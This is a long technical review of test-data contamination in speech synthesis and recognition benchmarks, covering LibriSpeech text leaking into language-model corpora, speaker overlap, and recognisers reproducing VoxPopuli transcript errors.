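Separation between training and test data is harder to establish for systems with more varied training data. OmniVoice's 581,000 hours of training audio come from 50 open datasets, including Common Voice, a public collection of sentences read by volunteers, and LibriTTS, which derives from LibriSpeech. Its tests include the English part of Seed-TTS, whose clips come from Common Voice, and a version of LibriSpeech test-clean. Zhu and colleagues describe repairing poor audio and discarding faulty transcripts, but not removing test clips or test speakers. They may have used only the official training portions of these datasets, so overlap is possible but not established. They also list the hours of training audio for competing systems, up to five million for Qwen3-TTS, but these totals can't be used to check for overlap.

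The paper's own results suggest that any overlap had little effect. It also reports a version of the model trained only on Emilia, about 100,000 hours of Chinese and English speech from online sources. On the English Seed-TTS test, this version had a word error rate of 1.72% and a speaker similarity of 0.717, against 1.60% and 0.741 for the full model. That difference includes the benefit of all the additional data as well as any effect of overlap. However, some test speakers could also be in Emilia, and this is hard to check because online audio seldom comes with a reliable list of speakers.

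### Seen and unseen speakers

Research on removing voices from synthesisers provides a more direct measurement. Kim and colleagues trained Voicebox, another cloning model, on Libriheavy and picked ten of the dataset's speakers at random, each with about 20 minutes of audio. They also trained a second model from scratch without those ten speakers, a comparison that benchmark studies usually lack.

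| Similarity to the clip | The ten speakers | LibriSpeech test-clean speakers, absent from both models' training data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model | 0.708 | 0.649 |
| Model retrained without the ten | 0.687 | 0.643 |

The original model scored 0.059 higher on seen speakers than on unseen ones, but only 0.021 of that gap came from training on the seen speakers. Another 0.044 arose because those ten voices were easier to copy, even for the model that had never trained on them. The remaining −0.006 reflects a small change in the unseen speakers' scores between the two models. Having a speaker in the training data therefore added very little, on a scale where real recordings of the same person and of different people differ by 0.57. Word error rate on the ten speakers also barely changed, from 2.1% to 2.2%.

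One retraining run with ten speakers can't determine the size of such a small effect. Kim and colleagues also chose speakers with typical amounts of audio, and the effect might be larger for someone with hundreds of hours in the training data.

An older comparison also suggests that cloning systems may score lower on unseen speakers because those speakers are harder to clone. Wang and colleagues compared VALL-E with YourTTS, which had trained on 97 of the 108 speakers in VCTK, a collection of English speech in many accents. With ten-second clips, YourTTS's similarity score was 0.394 on all the speakers and 0.344 on the 11 it had not seen. VALL-E, which had trained on none of the speakers, also fell, from 0.484 to 0.414, and even the real recordings fell from 0.620 to 0.586. With three-second clips, however, YourTTS fell by 0.026 while VALL-E rose slightly, and 11 speakers are too few to resolve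 the disagreement between the two sets of results.

Lertpetchpun and colleagues found a possible effect of training that similarity scores do not show. Their synthesiser, StyleTTS2, cloned 15 speakers seen in training with a similarity of 0.88 and 15 unseen speakers with 0.90. They then retrained it not to copy those voices. They measured suppression as the probability that a clip in a permitted voice gets a higher similarity than a clip in a forbidden one, where 0.5 means no suppression and 1 means complete suppression. The best result was 0.77 for seen speakers and 0.81 for unseen ones, so the seen voices seemed harder to suppress.

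The method that scored 0.81 also raised the word error rate on the forbidden voices to 18%. The method that scored 0.77 on seen speakers scored practically the same on unseen ones, at 0.78. Two other methods showed gaps of about 0.1 in the same direction. Training may embed a voice more firmly in the weights, but this has no visible effect on how well the unmodified model copies it.

### New text in five synthesisers

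Voice cloning tests usually combine a new voice with a new sentence. Rossenbach, Schlüter and Sakti (2024), in *On the Problem of Text-To-Speech Model Selection for Synthetic Data Generation*, measured the effect of new text separately. They trained five synthesisers, which differed only in the component that generates the sound, on the same 100 hours of LibriSpeech, with 251 speakers. Each produced about 28,000 utterances under three conditions: the training sentences in their original speakers' voices, the same sentences with the speakers shuffled, and an equal number of new sentences from another part of LibriSpeech.

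The researchers evaluated each synthetic set by training a new recogniser on it and testing that recogniser on real recordings. If a synthesiser had memorised its training data perfectly, it would reproduce those data in the first condition, and the recogniser would do as well as one trained on real speech. The table gives word error rates on the harder of LibriSpeech's two test sets, where a recogniser trained on real speech scored 14.9%.

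| Synthesiser | Same text and speaker | Same text, speakers shuffled | New text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Transformer | 32.5% | 33.5% | 33.7% |
| LSTM, all frames in parallel | 30.0% | 30.2% | 30.5% |
| LSTM, one step at a time | 26.3% | 27.1% | 28.4% |
| Glow-TTS | 31.0% | 32.9% | 34.9% |
| Grad-TTS | 28.0% | 30.1% | 30.0% |

Replacing the text made little difference for three of the five models. For Grad-TTS, the entire drop in performance came from shuffling the speakers, which paired voices and sentences from the training data in new ways. Glow-TTS's performance dropped most on new text, possibly because it already had trouble with pronunciation.

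No synthesiser came close to the 14.9% that perfect memorisation would have allowed. Rossenbach and colleagues suggest that the models were too small to fit even 100 hours of speech. A much larger model might memorise more, which might widen the gap between old and new text.

These results do not necessarily contradict the finding that Tacotron 2 and FastSpeech 2 lose a pitch pattern on words absent from their training data, because the two experiments tested different kinds of new text. Rossenbach and colleagues' new sentences came from similar audiobooks and would have consisted mostly of words in the training data. The researchers also gave the synthesisers each word's speech sounds, taken mainly from a pronouncing dictionary, so the models did not have to work out pronunciation from spelling.

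An average error rate over running text also hides trouble with rare words. Suppose 30 words in a 1,000-word test are absent from the training data, and a synthesiser garbles 10% of those but only 2% of the rest. Its word error rate would be 2.24%, compared with 2% if it garbled the new words no more often than the others.

A recogniser can identify a "p" without the slight rise in pitch after it, so a synthesiser can produce an intelligible new word while getting its pitch wrong. In *Training Text-to-Speech Model with Purely Synthetic Data*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a small synthesiser on sets of roughly equal duration but with different numbers of distinct sentences. Intelligibility improved little beyond 285 sentences, which already contained 68 of the 69 speech sounds in their inventory. A model trained on so few sentences cannot have stored most of the words in its test,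 so it must be assembling them from sounds.

Word error rate stopped improving at about 50 training speakers, but similarity to the target voice kept improving up to about 500. The same synthesiser can therefore generalise well to new sentences, less well to new voices, and poorly to the pitch of individual words.

### Test sets made by a synthesiser

Tests of speech recognisers can also overlap with the training data if one synthesiser produces both the training and the test recordings. Goodarzi and colleagues used OmniVoice to clone children's voices from single clips of about four seconds. They trained the recogniser Whisper-small on the cloned speech, then tested it on real recordings of children telling stories and on synthetic speech in cloned voices that were not used in training.

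| Extra training for Whisper-small | Word error rate, real children | Word error rate, synthetic children |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 19.8% | 7.7% |
| Synthetic speech | 16.4% | 2.1% |
| Real recordings | 8.8% | 4.4% |

Even without this extra training, the synthetic child speech was easier to understand than the real speech (first row), partly because the researchers had removed fillers such as "um" from the text before synthesis. Training on synthetic speech then cut the error rate by 73% on the synthetic test but only 17% on the real one, presumably because the recogniser had adapted to OmniVoice's way of speaking as well as to children's. The researchers also divided the recordings by voice and not by sentence, so some test sentences may have occurred in training in another voice.

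The synthetic test ranks the two trained recognisers in the wrong order. The one trained on real recordings made about half as many errors as the other on real children's speech, but twice as many on synthetic speech. Goodarzi and colleagues recommend always pairing a synthetic test with real recordings.

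## Speech recognisers whose language model has read the test transcripts

A speech recogniser can have an advantage when tested on recordings it has never processed if its language model was trained on the books or encyclopaedia articles that the recorded words come from. *Evaluation of LLMs in Speech is Often Flawed* (Tseng, Parcollet and colleagues, 2025) measures how common this overlap is for two public benchmarks, LibriSpeech and Common Voice, and how much it changes the results.

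### How a language model becomes part of a recogniser

A speech recogniser has to account for which words are likely as well as how they sound. "Their" and "there" sound the same, for example, but the neighbouring words usually show which is meant. The LibriSpeech benchmark comes with text for learning such patterns, and this text contains none of the sentences in the test sets. Developers who use a large language model lose this safeguard, because the model has already been trained on a much larger body of text that someone else chose.

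*Data-Centric Lessons To Improve Speech-Language Pretraining* (Udandarao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) describes three parts found in most recent systems that combine speech and text. A speech encoder turns the audio into a sequence of lists of numbers, each describing a short stretch of sound. A small connecting layer converts these lists into the format the language model uses for its own tokens. The language model then receives the converted audio, usually with an instruction to transcribe it, and writes the transcript one token at a time.

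Tseng and colleagues built recognisers of this kind and trained only the connecting layer, on LibriSpeech's official training recordings. They left the weights of the encoder and the language model unchanged, so this training did not remove anything the language model had memorised from books.

LibriSpeech contains about 1,000 hours of audiobooks, read from texts on Project Gutenberg, an online library of free books. Many of the sentences in Common Voice come from Wikipedia. Both sites are standard sources of training data for language models. Gutenberg books are in the Pile, a public corpus of about 300 billion tokens, and in at least four other open corpora. Meta also trained its first Llama model on them, but has not disclosed the training data for later Llama models.

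### Finding the test sentences in a training corpus

LibriSpeech records which book each utterance comes from. Its two development sets, used for tuning, and its two test sets draw on 210 books. Tseng and colleagues searched the Pile for each of these books using MinHash, a method for finding near-duplicates, which the textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* illustrates with plagiarised and mirrored web pages. An exact search would have failed because copies of the same book differ slightly. For example, one has "in coloured silks" where another has "in silks".

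MinHash estimates the Jaccard similarity of two texts, which is the number of short word sequences that both texts contain divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. For example, if one text were "the ladies came down in coloured silks" and the other "the ladies came down in silks", together they would contain seven different pairs of adjacent words and share four, so their similarity would be 4/7, or about 0.57.

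Comparing every pair of long books in this way would be slow. MinHash instead gives each word pair a random number and keeps only the lowest number in each text. It then repeats this with new random numbers.

| Word pair | Found in | First numbering | Second numbering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the ladies | A and B | 52 | 40 |
| ladies came | A and B | 17 | 73 |
| came down | A and B | 88 | 6 |
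| down in | A and B | 31 | 95 |
| in coloured | A | 9 | 58 |
| coloured silks | A | 64 | 22 |
| in silks | B | 43 | 81 |
| **Lowest in A** | | 9 | 6 |
| **Lowest in B** | | 17 | 6 |

The lowest numbers match in the second numbering but not in the first. They match whenever the lowest of all seven numbers belongs to a shared pair, which happens with probability 4/7. Over many numberings, the share of matches therefore approaches the Jaccard similarity. With 400 numberings, the estimate is typically within about 0.05, and the computer stores only 400 numbers per book.

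Tseng and colleagues matched whole books rather than single sentences, which makes the comparison less sensitive to small differences such as a missing word. They checked candidate matches by hand and found that documents with a similarity above 0.7 were copies of the same book and those below it were not. The books they found in the Pile contain 6,873 of the 11,126 utterances (62%) in LibriSpeech's development and test sets. This count assumes that the Pile includes every sentence of a matched book, so it may be slightly too high.

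For Common Voice, they looked for Wikipedia articles containing the exact test sentence, then checked whether articles with those titles were in the Pile. This matched 10,388 of 32,796 English development and test utterances, or 32%. The search missed sentences that differ slightly from the article, such as "For over one hundred" instead of "For more than one hundred". It may also have counted sentences that are not in the Pile, because Wikipedia articles change and the Pile's copy may lack a sentence that the current version contains.

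Audits of text benchmarks more often look for shared runs of words. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) follows a widely used rule that flags a test item if any 13 consecutive words also occur in the training corpus, and then scores the model again without the flagged items. This rule would work poorly for Common Voice, because many of its sentences have fewer than 13 words and could never be flagged.

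### Why finished models could not settle the question

Pythia is a series of open language models trained on the Pile. Tseng and colleagues restored the capitals and punctuation that LibriSpeech transcripts lack, then measured Pythia's perplexity on the leaked and non-leaked sentences. Perplexity was slightly lower on the leaked sentences, which is what memorisation would produce.

The leaked sentences might also have been easier to predict in the first place. To check, they trained n-gram models on LibriSpeech's own language-modelling text, which contains neither group of sentences. N-gram models predict each word from the few words before it, using counts from a corpus. The leaked sentences were also more predictable under these models, which could not have memorised them.

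This difference in difficulty makes a gap between seen and unseen items ambiguous, but it does not prove that Pythia memorised nothing. An n-gram model is much cruder than Pythia, so its gap doesn't show how large Pythia's would have been without the leak, and subtracting one from the other would not reliably measure the leak's effect. Tseng and colleagues concluded that they needed models trained both with and without the test sentences.

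### Training with and without 82 books

The researchers trained pairs of language models from scratch, using Pythia's design at three sizes (1.4, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters). Most models trained on 30 billion tokens, about a tenth of the Pile. At that length, the largest took 15 days on eight high-end graphics cards. For one model in each pair, the researchers added the 82 books that contain LibriSpeech test or development sentences and were missing from the Pile. Both models in a pair trained for the same number of steps.

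"Leaked" therefore refers here to the sentences from those 82 books, which were the non-leaked ones in the Pythia comparison. The other sentences, now called "non-leaked", come from books that were already in the Pile, so both models in a pair may have seen some of them. The label is slightly misleading, but the comparison between the two models is still fair because only the 82 books were added to one model's training data and not the other's.

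In one pair, perplexity on the leaked sentences was 126.34 without the books and 123.84 with them. The average word became about 2% more probable, and because the probabilities multiply, a 20-word sentence became about one and a half times as probable. The leaked sentences became more probable in every pair, with the largest change in the largest model. The remaining sentences did not improve as much, and in the comparison across model sizes they became slightly less probable.

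Three further comparisons used the same approach:

- **Two copies of each book.** In the 1.4-billion-parameter model, perplexity fell by 4.7 on the leaked sentences and by 0.8 on the others. This is a realistic case, since the first Llama model was trained on each Gutenberg book about twice.
- **Other books of the same kind.** A model trained on more old books might simply get better at predicting old books. The researchers therefore mixed in 82 random books from LibriSpeech's training set. Perplexity fell by only 0.6 on the leaked sentences and 0.3 on the others, so most of the effect depends on the particular books.
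- **More training data.** Between 15 and 60 billion tokens, the drop in perplexity on the leaked sentences stayed about the same.

The last result suggests that a large corpus does not dilute the effect of a few leaked books. But the corpus sizes tested span only a fourfold range and end well below those used for current models, and experiments on planted test items have given conflicting results about dilution. The other results are stronger evidence because they come close to the counterfactual definition of memorisation, and the control with other books rules out the most obvious alternative explanation.

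### From probabilities to transcription errors

Tseng and colleagues then put the language models into recognisers. They trained some recognisers to output normal punctuated text, which resembles the books, and others to output lower-case text without punctuation, which is how LibriSpeech is usually scored. They trained each recogniser five times from different random starting points and averaged the results.

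The table gives results for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. The number before each arrow is for the language model trained without the 82 books, and the number after it for the one trained with them. LibriSpeech calls its easier recordings "clean" and its harder ones "other".

| LibriSpeech set | Perplexity, punctuated: leaked | Perplexity, punctuated: non-leaked | Word error rate, plain: leaked | Word error rate, plain: non-leaked |
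| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dev-clean | 1.610 → 1.603 | 1.599 → 1.607 | 3.59% → 3.77% | 3.28% → 2.77% |
| dev-other | 1.858 → 1.834 | 1.821 → 1.829 | 6.51% → 5.93% | 7.39% → 7.01% |
| test-clean | 1.611 → 1.604 | 1.608 → 1.619 | 3.94% → 3.50% | 3.96% → 3.61% |
| test-other | 1.860 → 1.854 | 1.804 → 1.812 | 6.85% → 6.97% | 6.88% → 6.89% |

Perplexity is far lower than before because the model now has the audio, which is enough to identify most words. In the punctuated recogniser, all four leaked sets became more probable and all four non-leaked sets less probable. The changes are tiny, but always in the direction expected from memorisation.

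The error rates show no such pattern. On the leaked sentences, the word error rate fell in two of the four test sets and rose in the other two. Averaged over all four, it fell by 0.18 percentage points on the leaked sentences and by 0.31 on the non-leaked ones. Memory of the 82 books can't explain an improvement that is larger on sentences from other books. The punctuated recogniser's character error rate also changed inconsistently, with average improvements of 0.19 points on the leaked sentences and 0.13 on the others. The researchers read through the mistakes and saw no obvious difference between the recognisers.

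Even the shift in probabilities is less clear for plain text, where perplexity fell by about 0.006 on the leaked sentences and 0.004 on the others. Memorised text may be less useful when the output has a different format, or the model trained with the extra books may be slightly better overall by chance. The five repetitions cannot rule out the second explanation if they all used the same pair of language models, which seems likely because training one takes a lot of compute.

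Tseng and colleagues suggest that the change in probability is usually too small to alter the ranking of the candidate transcripts. Their recogniser keeps the four most probable partial transcripts at each step and outputs the best one at the end. If the audio makes one candidate nine times as probable as the next, raising the odds by a few per cent doesn't change the output. The ranking can change only when candidates are nearly tied, which is rare in clear recordings of read speech.

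As with Pythia, comparing leaked with non-leaked sentences would have been misleading. On dev-other, the recogniser whose language model was trained on the 82 books had an error rate 1.08 points lower on leaked sentences than on non-leaked ones. The gap was 0.88 points even when the language model had not been trained on the books.

### Published comparisons between recognisers

A leaked transcript is most likely to distort a comparison between a recogniser that contains a large language model and one that does not. If two recognisers use the same language model, they share any advantage from the leak, so a difference between them is more likely to come from something else.

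*Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) describes a public ranking of speech recognisers by average word error rate. LibriSpeech supplies two of its eight test sets for short English recordings. In the March 2026 ranking, six of the top ten recognisers produced their transcripts with a language model that had been trained on large text corpora. The top recogniser, which did not use such a model, had an average error rate of 5.42%, and the third, which did, had 5.52%.

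A drop of 0.4 points on both LibriSpeech sets would lower the average by 0.1 points, enough to close that gap. Tseng and colleagues measured some changes that large, but they went in both directions and did not favour the leaked sentences. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that leaked text determines which system leads the ranking, and even less reason to trust differences of a tenth of a point.

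The ranking has two defences against contamination. It uses several test sets, so an unusually good result on one of them stands out. One of the English sets, recordings of TED talks, also has a licence that forbids commercial use, which may discourage companies from training on the recordings. The licence does less to keep the words out of a language model, because transcripts of talks are available online separately from the dataset.

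*SENS-ASR* (2026), which describes a recogniser for live speech, cannot rule out that the language model Mistral-7B was trained on text from LibriSpeech or the TED talks. Mistral only paraphrased training transcripts and is not part of the finished recogniser. This removes the most direct route for memorised text, though the paper acknowledges that some could still enter the recogniser through the paraphrases.

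Leaked text can also be wrongly blamed for an advantage. Muchai, Mwangi and colleagues (2026), in *PazaBench*, compared 52 recognisers on 39 African languages. The version of Meta's largest Omnilingual model that they classify as based on a language model had a median word error rate of 34%, against 39% for a version of similar size with no text decoder. They mention overlap with training text as a possible reason why recognisers based on language models were more accurate. But Srivastav and colleagues classify a later version of the same model as having an ordinary decoder, rather than one pretrained on large text corpora. If the version in *PazaBench* also had an ordinary decoder, it could not have memorised such text, and its lead must have another cause.

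Contamination of the recordings themselves would be more serious. *Subtitle-Aligned Fine-Tuning of Whisper for Swiss German ASR* (2026) points to a published recogniser whose documentation lists "All Swiss German Dialects Test Set" among its training and evaluation datasets, without clearly separating the two uses. Tseng and colleagues' results cannot show how much such a recogniser gains, because only the text leaked in their experiments.

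### Spoken questions whose answers are in the training text

Memorised text could matter more when a model answers a spoken question than when a recogniser transcribes a sentence, because the audio contains the words to transcribe but not the answer to the question.

Udandarao and colleagues, mostly at Apple, trained a model with 3.8 billion parameters to do this. Besides recordings from the web, they used two synthetic datasets, made by passing web text through a speech synthesiser. Krist contains passages from informative web pages, and Quest contains questions and answers. Both raised the model's scores on average, and the researchers wanted to know whether the web text had included test questions.

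They searched the text behind both datasets for any run of 6 to 13 tokens that also occurred in a test question or its answer. Short runs catch more copies but produce many false alarms. A question about Germany's democratic government matched a biography of the American pilot James Doolittle because both contained "in the 1920s and early 1930s". Other matches were useful to the model. A question about the substance between the lens and the retina matched a dictionary entry for "vitreous" that contained the answer.

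The search flagged 0.4% of the questions in Spoken-Web-Questions, 2.5% in Spoken-TriviaQA and 7.7% (23 of 300) in Spoken-LLaMA-Questions. For each of four models on each of the three tests, the researchers compared accuracy after removing the flagged questions with accuracy after removing the same number at random. Only one of the 12 comparisons was statistically significant at the 1% level. The probability of getting at least one such result by chance in 12 comparisons is about 11%.

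On Spoken-LLaMA-Questions, the model in question scored 48.0% with the flagged questions removed and 50.3% with random questions removed instead. From these percentages, we can calculate that it answered 18 of the 23 flagged questions correctly, or 78%, compared with 48% of the rest. The other two models trained on Krist also did better on the flagged questions, while the model trained on Quest without Krist did slightly worse on them.

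Udandarao and colleagues conclude that contamination does not play a major role, because the synthetic data raised scores on this test by far more than the roughly 2 points the model lost when the flagged questions were removed. This is convincing for Quest, which raised the score by 19 points. It is less convincing for a mixture in which synthetic data made up 60% of the speech, because that mixture raised the score by only 2.0 points over web recordings alone.

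The flagged questions may also have been easier. The researchers already had a model trained without either synthetic dataset, and its accuracy on the same 23 questions would have helped distinguish between the two explanations. They acknowledge that only retraining would establish the cause, and that they did not search the web recordings.

### Recording text that nobody has published

Another way to avoid leaked transcripts is to record new ones. Hugging Face, which hosts the Open ASR Leaderboard, added about 30 hours of private English recordings from two data companies (*Adding Benchmaxxer Repellant to the Open ASR Leaderboard*, 2026). Developers submit their recognisers and Hugging Face runs the test, so the transcripts stay hidden. It reports only averages over several sets, to make it harder to tune a recogniser to one company's data. The private recordings do not count towards the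 default ranking, partly because both companies also sell training data. A recogniser trained on similar recordings from the same company could have an advantage even if the test recordings were not in its training data.

Hao, Amooie and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?*, used new recordings to test a different way of adding a language model to a speech recogniser. They worked on West Frisian, which has about 400,000 speakers in the north of the Netherlands. A conventional recogniser produced its five best guesses at each sentence, and a language model then wrote a corrected version from those guesses without access to the audio.

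Memorisation is a particular concern with Frisian because little text exists in the language, so training and test data are likely to come from the same few sources. It is also a concern because the language model can write words that appear in none of the recogniser's guesses. For one Common Voice sentence, the five guesses began with "de wine" or "de wiene", followed by "mat", "moat" or "hat". OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrote "der wiene mar" ("there were only"), which was correct. It might have derived this from Frisian grammar, or it might have memorised the sentence.

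Asking a closed model to pick out real test sentences gives only weak evidence that it has read them before. *ASR Error Correction using Large Language Models* (2024) had GPT-4 choose between real LibriSpeech test sentences and rewritten versions. GPT-4 scored 0.33 at picking the real ones, and the older GPT-3.5 scored 0.07. Guessing between two sentences should give about 0.5, so the scores suggest little more than that GPT-4 recognised more of the sentences than GPT-3.5 did.

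Hao and colleagues therefore made a second test set. It has 103 sentences from a Frisian storybook that they could not find online in electronic form, and 100 sentences that a native speaker wrote for the study. Four men read the sentences aloud, producing 811 recordings.

| Word error rate | Common Voice | Unpublished sentences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recogniser alone | 13.5% | 21.1% |
| With a small language model trained on Common Voice | 12.1% | 19.2% |
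| Always choosing the best of the five guesses | 9.6% | 18.0% |
| Corrected by GPT-5.1 | 8.9% | 13.8% |

GPT-5.1 reduced the number of errors by about a third on both Common Voice and the unpublished sentences. On both, it did better than always picking the best of the recogniser's five guesses, so it can supply missing words in sentences that it is very unlikely to have seen. It fixed 45% of the individual errors in Common Voice and 43% in the unpublished sentences, and about four in five of its changes were right on each set. If it had relied heavily on recall, it should have done clearly better on Common Voice.

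Recall may still have helped on Common Voice despite the similar figures, since the errors in the unpublished sentences may have been easier to fix. The new test shows that the method works on new text, which matters more to most users, but it can't measure how much of the Common Voice result came from recall.

The 100 newly written sentences are less likely to have been in the training data than the half of the set taken from the printed storybook, which a company could have scanned for training even though no copy is online. Separate scores for the two halves would show whether this affects the results. Even the new sentences may end up in later training data, since the test sent guesses at their wording to OpenAI.

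## Speech recognisers that reproduce the errors of a benchmark

A speech recogniser can produce a correct transcript by recognising the spoken words or by reproducing text it has memorised. Errors in a benchmark's reference transcripts can help distinguish the two. Suppose the speaker says "Thank you, Mr President" but the reference has only "Mr President". A recogniser that also writes only "Mr President" cannot be relying on the sound of the words alone. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (Lebryk, Ayllon and colleagues, 2026) looked for such cases in 11 open speech recognisers and found that those with the best scores on a widely used benchmark were also the most likely to reproduce its errors.

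### Planted recordings too fast to understand

*Unintended Memorization in Large ASR Models, and How to Mitigate It* (2023) had earlier used a different test to separate memorisation from speech recognition. It had a synthesiser read out random sequences of seven common words, then added the recordings to the training data of two recognisers, repeating each one between 1 and 16 times. At normal speed the experiment revealed little, because recognisers could transcribe such recordings well without having trained on them, which left little room for memorisation to improve the results.

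The researchers then made the synthesiser speak four times as fast. A recogniser trained without any fast recordings got almost every character in them wrong. Recognisers trained on some of the fast recordings transcribed those accurately but failed on other fast recordings, so they must have memorised the ones they got right. When a recording had appeared 16 times in training, the larger recogniser almost always transcribed it better than any of 20,000 similar recordings it had not seen. Limiting how far any single recording could change the weights removed nearly all of this memorisation.

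Recognisers can therefore memorise audio, at least under extreme conditions. But this test requires planting recordings in the training data. Lebryk and colleagues wanted one that works on models that have already been trained.

### Wrong references in VoxPopuli

The researchers mainly used the English part of VoxPopuli, a collection of speeches from the European Parliament and one of the eight test sets in the Open ASR Leaderboard's main English ranking. Its reference transcripts are known to contain many errors. To find them, the researchers transcribed the test clips with four recognisers and looked for places where all four transcripts differed from the reference. They found 1,113 errors in 745 clips, about 40% of the test set. Just over half were wrong words, and the rest were words missing from the reference or added to it. In a subset that human annotators had also checked, the annotators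 had marked 93% of the errors found this way.

The six recognisers with the lowest word error rates on VoxPopuli, between 5.4% and 5.8%, reproduced 18–30% of the errors. The other five, with word error rates of 6.5% or more, reproduced 10% or less.

Four of those five were the recognisers whose votes determined what counted as an error. Each would automatically have had a rate of zero on the errors it helped to flag, so the researchers scored it only on errors flagged by the other three. Two further results suggest that the choice of voters did not create the pattern. OpenAI's Whisper, which had no vote, had the lowest rate, at 2%. On errors marked by human annotators, the six reproduced 38–52% and the other five 7–19%.

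The flagged errors affect about 3% of the words in the references. The six leading recognisers reproduced 22% of these errors on average and the other five 5%, a difference of 17 percentage points. Since 17% of 3% is about 0.5%, reproducing errors gave the leading group an estimated advantage of roughly half a point in word error rate. The two groups are at least 0.7 points apart, so this accounts for much of the leading group's advantage but probably not all of it. Half a point on VoxPopuli changes an average over eight test sets by 0.06 points, slightly more than the 0.05 points between first and second place in the March 2026 ranking published by Srivastav and colleagues.

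Lebryk and colleagues work at Hume AI, which sells voice models and runs its own benchmark. In the benchmark's announcement, *Introducing Real World VoiceEQ*, the company offers to evaluate other companies' models with it. Hume AI therefore has a commercial interest in showing that public benchmarks are unreliable. It has also published the scripts and the recognisers' raw output, so others can check the results.

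### Silenced numbers and audio lift

The researchers also silenced a number in the audio, along with a short stretch on either side, and checked whether the recogniser wrote it anyway. In one VoxPopuli clip the speaker says "we also had 50 international US experts". With "50" silenced, the remaining audio gives no good reason to prefer 50 to 20 or 80.

Some numbers are easier to guess, though. Lebryk, Bezzam and Baird, in *Measuring benchmark optimization in speech recognition*, describe a clip about "the 2011 draft budget" in which one of the 11 recognisers supplied the silenced year. A model that knows something about European politics might guess 2011 from the rest of the speech. To allow for guesses from the text, the researchers calculated what they call audio lift:

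> audio lift = (log p(number | clip with the number silenced) − log p(number | completely silent clip)) ÷ characters in the number

Here p is the probability that the model gives to the correct number. In both cases the model also receives the preceding words of the reference. Suppose it gives "50" a probability of 1% when the whole clip is silenced and 20% when only the number is silenced. Something in the rest of the recording has then made the correct number 20 times as probable. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.0, and dividing by the two characters in "50" gives a lift of 1.5.

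Cohere Transcribe, the recogniser that reproduced the most reference errors, had an average lift of 1.52. This alone does not prove memorisation, because the words after the silenced number can be a legitimate clue. The researchers therefore had a synthesiser read the same sentences in a stock voice and silenced the same numbers. Cohere's lift fell to 0.54, but Whisper's rose from 0.70 to 1.01, so synthetic speech does not reduce the lift in general.

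On VoxPopuli, Cohere wrote the missing number in 27% of 92 cases. It did so for 36% of the 62 numbers that were hardest to guess from the text, although guesses should have been less accurate on these. The highest rates on LibriSpeech, the audiobook benchmark, were around 40%. Some of the missing numbers there could come from the text of the books, which many language models were trained on.

### Spellings that sound the same

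VoxPopuli's reference transcripts always use "Mr" and LibriSpeech's always use "Mister". The two spellings sound the same, so a recogniser that outputs the right one each time must be detecting which benchmark the clip comes from.

For each recogniser, Lebryk and colleagues calculated how often it matched the reference on clips with one spelling and how often on clips with the other, and took the lower figure as its switch rate. A recogniser that always writes "Mister" matches every LibriSpeech clip and no VoxPopuli clip, so its switch rate is 0%. One that picks at random has an expected switch rate of at most about 50%. Six of the 11 recognisers scored significantly above 50%, and some reached about 90%.

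A similar test works within LibriSpeech, where some references use "anyone" and others the older "any one". Six of the 11 recognisers used the older spelling for a sentence ending "we should not shoot any one", and nine used the modern spelling for a sentence containing "the captain or anyone else of his time". Eight had switch rates above 50%.

This is the weakest of the three tests, because the words can be enough to predict the answer without the sound. Parliamentary speeches and old novels differ in vocabulary, and a model trained on many of both may use the spelling that suits the style, as a careful human transcriber might. Matching the spelling could improve a benchmark score without making the transcript less faithful to the audio.

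### What sets off the errors

Experiments that changed the recording but kept the words give stronger evidence. For the original "Thank you, Mr President" clip, six recognisers left out the thanks. When a synthesiser read the sentence in a clone of the same speaker's voice, five still left them out. When it used a clone of the voice of someone who spoke in the Parliament in 2026, after all 11 recognisers had finished training, only Microsoft's Phi-4 Multimodal left them out. With a stock voice, none did.

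Across all the flagged errors, the recognisers behaved roughly the same on clones of VoxPopuli test speakers as on the original recordings. Cohere reproduced less than 2% of the errors on clips with a stock voice, compared with 30% on the real clips. The researchers kept a synthetic clip only if at least one recogniser transcribed it perfectly. This made the synthetic clips unusually clear, but clarity alone cannot explain the drop, because the clones of test speakers passed the same check.

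The table shows the percentage of reference errors that each recogniser reproduced under several conditions. The last column gives results for new recordings, which have their own reference errors.

| Recogniser | Original VoxPopuli clip | Clip cut to the words around the error | Ordinary conversation added at the end | Internal pattern removed | Parliament recordings from 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
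| Cohere Transcribe | 30 | 13 | 6 | 4 | 12 |
| Canary-Qwen | 23 | 12 | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Granite Speech | 21 | 12 | 20 | 14 | 12 |
| Higgs Audio | 21 | 12 | 3 | – | 17 |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 19 | 9 | 5 | 20 | 19 |
| Parakeet | 18 | 8 | 6 | 1 | 12 |
| Qwen3-ASR | 9 | 9 | 4 | – | 9 |
| Moonshine | 6 | 7 | 4 | – | 10 |
| Voxtral | 4 | 5 | 3 | – | 13 |
| Kimi-Audio | 3 | 6 | 4 | – | 14 |
| Whisper | 2 | 5 | 2 | – | 7 |

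Cutting the clip down to about a word on either side of the error roughly halved the rates at which the six leading recognisers reproduced it. They could therefore often recognise the spoken words but wrote something else when given the full clip. Translation results also suggested this. In a set of clips whose reference transcripts omit the speaker's opening thanks, Phi-4 never transcribed the thanks but included them in 61% of its Spanish translations.

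With eight seconds of ordinary conversation added to the end of a clip, five of the six recognisers reproduced only 3–6% of the errors, while adding more VoxPopuli audio left their rates unchanged. Adding VoxPopuli audio to synthetic clips in the voices of 2026 speakers made the same five reproduce 4–10 percentage points more of the errors than adding ordinary conversation did. Granite Speech's rate barely changed in either experiment.

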